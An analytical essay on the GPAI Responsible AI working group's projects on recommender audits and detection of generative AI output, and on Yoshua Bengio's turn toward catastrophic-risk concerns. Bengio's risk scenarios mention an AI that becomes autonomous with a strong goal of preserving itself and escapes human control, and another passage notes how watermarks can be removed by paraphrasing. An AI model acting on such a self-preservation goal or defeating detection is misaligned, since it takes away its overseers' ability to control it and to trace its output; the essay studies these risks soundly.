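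Knott and colleagues welcomed the scheme but did not want their study to wait for the software, which Huszár and colleagues had not needed. News of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter came as their report went to press.

The first phase ended in November 2023. In its account for the UK Government, OpenMined lists deployments at Dailymotion, a French video site, and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. It does not list Twitter, although *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions a similar collaboration with Twitter. Four outside researchers took part. They wrote their code on mock data and sent it to the company, which could approve or reject it before running it on real data.

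LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows of data, according to OpenDP, the project that provided the privacy software. Each row recorded the post at the top of a user's feed in one session. The software added random noise to every answer so the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. LinkedIn also limited how much information the researchers could extract in total.

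The pilot showed that outsiders could study a platform's private data safely, but the questions it addressed were modest. At Dailymotion, the researchers found that the recommender did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reported that the top 10% of videos there received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. None of the analyses it lists concerned terrorist content, and they used records of what the platforms had recommended rather than a randomised comparison of users, so the pilot did not answer the working group's original question.

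CEIMIA's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* acknowledges that the attempt to pilot the study met "some challenges". The wider research network that was supposed to follow was still an aspiration in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

### What EU law allows in 2026

The pilot depended on companies' goodwill, whereas Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers vetted by a national regulator a legal right to obtain non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content,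 or measures against those risks. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

The rules list the results of A/B tests as an example of data that researchers can request, so researchers can now ask for results from the kind of experiments Knott and colleagues wanted to use. However, in 2022 Knott and colleagues had pointed out that a similar provision for regulators covered tests a company had already run and did not let regulators demand a particular new one. They thought the law's separate duty to assess risks might allow such a demand. Vetted researchers face much the same limit, because if no company has measured engagement with extremist content in a randomised test, Article 40 gives them no clear power to make one do so.

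### The proposal for detection tools

In 2023, as attention shifted to generative AI, the project moved from how platforms spread content to how people could tell where it came from. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release* proposed that any organisation releasing a generative model to the public should first have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its output. Anyone could then use a free tool to check whether the model had produced a given text or image. Knott and Pedreschi wrote the paper with both former co-chairs, Bengio and Chatila, and with Stuart Russell, Tapabrata Chakraborti, Susan Leavy, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, David Eyers, Andrew Trotman, Paul Teal and Przemyslaw Biecek.

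The obvious objection was that detectors did not work well. OpenAI withdrew its detector for AI-written text in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. A detector that looks only at style becomes less reliable as models write more like people, and its mistakes can lead to false accusations, for instance against students. The reply was that a model's developer can use methods that outsiders cannot. It can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a program can detect but readers do not notice. It can also log everything the model produces and search the log for a match.

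Paraphrasing can destroy a watermark. A log is harder to evade because it can be searched for similar meaning as well as identical words, but it requires storing what users generate, which puts their privacy at risk. Neither method works well for models that people can download, because users can switch off the watermark and the developer has no record of what they produce. Even a perfect tool for one model would not detect text from another, so a negative result could not prove that a person wrote the text.

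GPAI has credited the proposal with influencing the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) resembles the proposal, requiring providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The timing is also consistent with GPAI's claim. The European Commission's 2021 draft required disclosure of deepfakes but did not require providers to mark their output. Negotiators added that duty in the final talks, after the proposal had appeared.

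But the Act is weaker because it does not expressly require a free public detection tool, and it requires the marking to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". It also exempts systems that merely assist with standard editing. Lawmakers had other sources for the idea, including a promise that leading American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 to develop watermarks. The proposal may have contributed to Article 50(2), but the similarity and timing alone cannot show that it did.

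The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the marking duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems on the market before that date until 2 February 2027 to comply.

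## How the group's agenda relates to frontier AI safety

### The change of co-chairs

Bengio stopped co-chairing the working group ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Mila announced on 27 January 2022, in *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable*, that Régis had taken the post for a term ending in 2024. Mila gave no reason for the change. Bengio dates his change of view on AI risk to 2023, so that shift can hardly have been why he left the post. He remained a member and continued to co-lead the drug discovery project.

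Régis told Mila that her role included proposing projects, leading plenary meetings and overseeing the make-up of subgroups. She wanted to work on human rights, inclusion and responsible innovation, priorities that largely continued the group's existing direction.

Chatila was still co-chair in November 2022. The final version of GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, a web page from about 2024, lists Francesca Rossi of IBM and Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, as co-chairs. Its list of participants includes Régis and Stuart Russell but not Chatila or Bengio.

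### Similar tools for different dangers

Neither summit report that Bengio and Chatila signed discusses loss of human control over AI or the use of AI to cause a catastrophe. Among the early projects, the drug discovery report came closest, with a warning about sharing information on dangerous viruses. However, the 2020 landscape review proposed several tools that people working on frontier AI safety also use.

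| Tool | Purpose in the landscape review | Purpose in frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Compare AI systems across countries, within subjects such as health or climate | Find out whether a model could help with a serious attack or escape human control |
| Early warning | Notice new global problems, such as poor preparation for a pandemic | Notice dangerous capabilities before they cause harm |
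| Audits | Check that AI is fair, accountable and useful to society | Check that a developer's safeguards against severe harm work |

Two of the proposed metrics are more relevant to frontier safety than they appear in the table. The Future Society wanted to measure whether a system avoids "corner solutions" and whether it can explore a problem safely. A corner solution is an extreme result that satisfies a system's formal objective but ignores something its designers forgot to include. Researchers who worry about loss of control study the same failure, because a more capable system could do more damage pursuing a badly chosen objective. But The Future Society proposed no special tests for the most capable models.

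The review's entry on the Asilomar AI Principles shows that the long-term debate had reached the group. One of the three categories of principles covers "longer-term issues". According to the entry, other sets of principles left such issues aside or actively avoided them, so "extremely crucial" questions were left for "indefinite 'future consideration'". By then 1,677 AI and robotics researchers had signed the Asilomar principles. The Future Society recorded the problem as a hurdle for this one initiative but did not turn it into a recommendation.

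The entry on Safety-Critical AI, a programme of the non-profit Partnership on AI, is mostly about near-term dangers. The programme's priority areas were healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles, although it had also advised companies on advanced language models. One of its difficulties was the division between people with near-term concerns and those with long-term ones.

The working group also had members who knew frontier AI well, including Russell, Pushmeet Kohli and Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by the time of GPAI's 2022 list. The group could have drawn on their expertise, but their membership does not show that they raised frontier AI safety at its meetings.

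### Bengio's change of view

Bengio knew the argument that humans could lose control of AI before he joined GPAI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He followed the reasoning but thought the danger was distant, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. He also thought it would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safeguards yet. He believed AI research was on a good course overall and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

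When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he suspected came mainly from more computing power and more or better training data. He had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. Reading more about safety convinced him that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also worried that people could adapt a harmless-looking model for malicious purposes at almost no cost.

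He wrote this recollection after he had changed his mind, but it fits the summit reports, which treat AI as a technology to direct towards good uses and regulate where it does harm.

In June 2023 Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, broke the danger down into four events and invited readers to estimate the probability of each, assuming no major change in regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
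- **B:** If A happens, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If A happens, someone instructs such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **D:** If A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

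The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, provided they are independent. If, for illustration, the four probabilities were 50%, 40%, 50% and 80%, the middle term would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the risk would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%. If the defences worked only half the time, the risk would rise to 17.5%. The answer depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check, and Bengio suggested averaging the views of many experts. The formula is more useful for showing where policy could help. Limiting access to dangerous systems would lower B and C, and stronger defences would raise D. The working group's projects had little bearing on the first three events, although its pandemic work might have strengthened the defences in D.

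Bengio kept his earlier concerns. He told the Associated Press that both the short-term and long-term dangers were "very serious" (Fortune, 2023). In the FAQ, he wanted faster development of AI for social good and described specialised systems as much safer than general ones, a category that would include most of the climate and drug discovery tools the group had promoted. He also called for identifying machine-generated content, both to protect democracy and to reduce existential risk. The detection proposal that he and Chatila signed the following month is therefore the clearest overlap between the group's work and his new concerns.

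Bengio's view of openness changed more. The drug discovery project had sought more open data, with an exception for dangerous information. He wrote that before 2023 he had never considered that some code should not be available to everyone. In the FAQ he argued for keeping the code and parameters of potentially dangerous general systems closed, ideally under neutral international organisations. Openness may conflict with safety for a general model that anyone can adapt, though it need not for a dataset of failed antibiotics.

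Bengio campaigned publicly for these views. According to the AI newsletter Obsolete, he and Geoffrey Hinton were the lead signatories of a 2023 statement that compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, a paper with the two as first authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". A year after the FAQ, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio described his continuing debates with sceptics, including his friend Yann LeCun.

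Bengio's technical answer grew out of the FAQ's idea of an AI that answers questions truthfully but has no goals of its own. He acknowledged that someone could easily build a program around such an AI that acts on its answers. He has since developed the idea into "Scientist AI", a design that trains a model to work out what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. He now argues that such a model could also become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

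Chatila's work for GPAI shows no similar break. In 2022 he was still co-leading the environment project, and he and Régis described recommender systems as the most widespread AI systems in use. The detection proposal dealt with generative AI, but mainly with its effects on trust and information. His views on loss of control are unclear from this work, so it would be wrong to present the former co-chairs as opponents in that debate.

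### Two ways to advise governments

Bengio has advised governments since 2023 mainly as chair of the International AI Safety Report. The countries at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, mandated the series. The first full edition appeared in 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks are emerging and how to manage them. An advisory panel had one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

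The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026*. It is therefore closer than GPAI's projects to the panel that Canada and France had in mind in 2018. GPAI's experts recommended policies, wrote guides for companies and tried to set up pilots. This gave governments specific things to adopt and made it easier to see when they did not. A review of the evidence can help governments that disagree about policy to agree on the facts, but they can then welcome it and do nothing. Its influence is at least as hard to trace as that of GPAI's projects. According to the press release for the 2026 edition, the findings would inform the AI Impact Summit in India, but that does not show what the participants did with them.

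The two bodies also worked at different speeds. In its 2022 report, GPAI's working group described a three-year cycle in which it would define the problem in the first year, study it in more depth in the second, and look for partners and ways to implement the results in the third. The group submitted its 2023 plan on 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. GPAI then had to change course mid-cycle.

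The United States government asked GPAI's experts for a quick analysis of generative AI, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). The experts held an online "town hall" on 15 May 2023, and a few days later the G7 brought GPAI into its Hiroshima process on advanced AI. A new project called SAFE was to bring together experts on generative AI from all the working groups. Most of the questions at the town hall concerned misinformation, discrimination, copyright, privacy and education. A workshop in Montréal that September also listed "value alignment" (making AI act on human values) and a "CERN for AI", an international research centre of the kind Bengio had suggested in June. The agenda had moved closer to frontier safety, but it still mainly concerned effects that people could already see.

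Most evidence of GPAI's effectiveness comes from GPAI itself. Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts, wrote in the same report that governments had incorporated some of the experts' work into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she did not name any. She also counted 18 projects delivered in 2023, but this number measures activity rather than results.

GPAI and the OECD integrated in mid-2024. According to a notice in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, experts had planned the group's older reports before then, so members of the two organisations had not approved them. The group's last projects under the old arrangements covered public-sector algorithms, social media, the environment, gender equality, community technology and ways to scale up responsible AI. None had loss of control as its stated subject.

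### Why the group left out the larger risks

One explanation is that the group overlooked these risks. Its own landscape review and Russell's book had warned of them, and its members had the expertise to recognize them. Bengio later wrote that he had been "short-sighted" to ignore how people could misuse AI research, and that he had been "looking the other way" about catastrophic outcomes. However, he was writing about his own career and did not say that GPAI should have chosen other projects.

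Bengio used to argue that nobody can make safety rules for a technology that does not exist yet, just as nobody could have written rules for airliners before the Wright brothers flew. In the FAQ, he answered that monitoring, capability tests, reporting requirements and audits do not depend on the exact form of the technology. That answer is a stronger criticism of the 2020 agenda than the lack of a project on superhuman AI. The international measurement system that the co-chairs dropped was designed for other harms and would have needed new tests, but it would have given governments some practice in measuring AI systems together before frontier models arrived.

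Others may think the group was right to put present harms first. Drug-resistant infections were already killing people, and social media recommenders were already in use. Attention to distant dangers can also draw effort away from people whom AI harms now. Bengio took this objection seriously but rejected the choice between present and future harms, arguing by analogy that future sea level rise still matters when climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that regulation, audits and tests could address both, and that publicity about existential risk had sped up political discussion of AI in general.

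He was probably right about the tools, but volunteers' time is harder to share. At the 2023 workshop, the organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people were interested, while the two on generative AI and other advances went ahead. The example is small, and generative AI differs from existential risk as a subject, but it shows that a new concern can displace an older one.

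The larger problem with this explanation is that it describes the agenda poorly. Drug discovery and most of the climate recommendations were about using AI to solve existing problems. Of the three projects in 2021, only the one on social media was mainly about harm from AI. The selection method may have contributed to this, because one of The Future Society's four factors was whether AI could help solve a problem. That factor fits disease and climate change more naturally than dangers that come from AI itself, though it did not rule such dangers out, since the social media project was still chosen.

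A third explanation, that the agenda followed governments' priorities and what experts believed at the time, accounts for more of the evidence. In March 2022 the group's members based new proposals on the Council's priorities, and a year later GPAI turned to generative AI after the American request. Even in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, the concerns India TV (2023) reported from GPAI's New Delhi declaration were misinformation, unemployment, fairness, intellectual property, privacy and threats to human rights and democracy.

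Bengio's belief in 2020 that the danger was far off was not unusual among experts. In a large 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, Obsolete reported, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060.

Governments' priorities explain why the group kept to its course after 2021 better than they explain why it chose that course. The group itself proposed the initial subjects in 2020, and nothing in the co-chairs' report suggests that governments had forbidden others. A median forecast of 2060 also allows for a much earlier date, and a small chance of a catastrophe can justify some preparation.

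The mandate helps explain why the safety report assessed the risks of advanced AI, since governments had asked about them. But Bengio, who worked on both the report and the group's agenda, had also changed his mind by then, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference came from the mandate.
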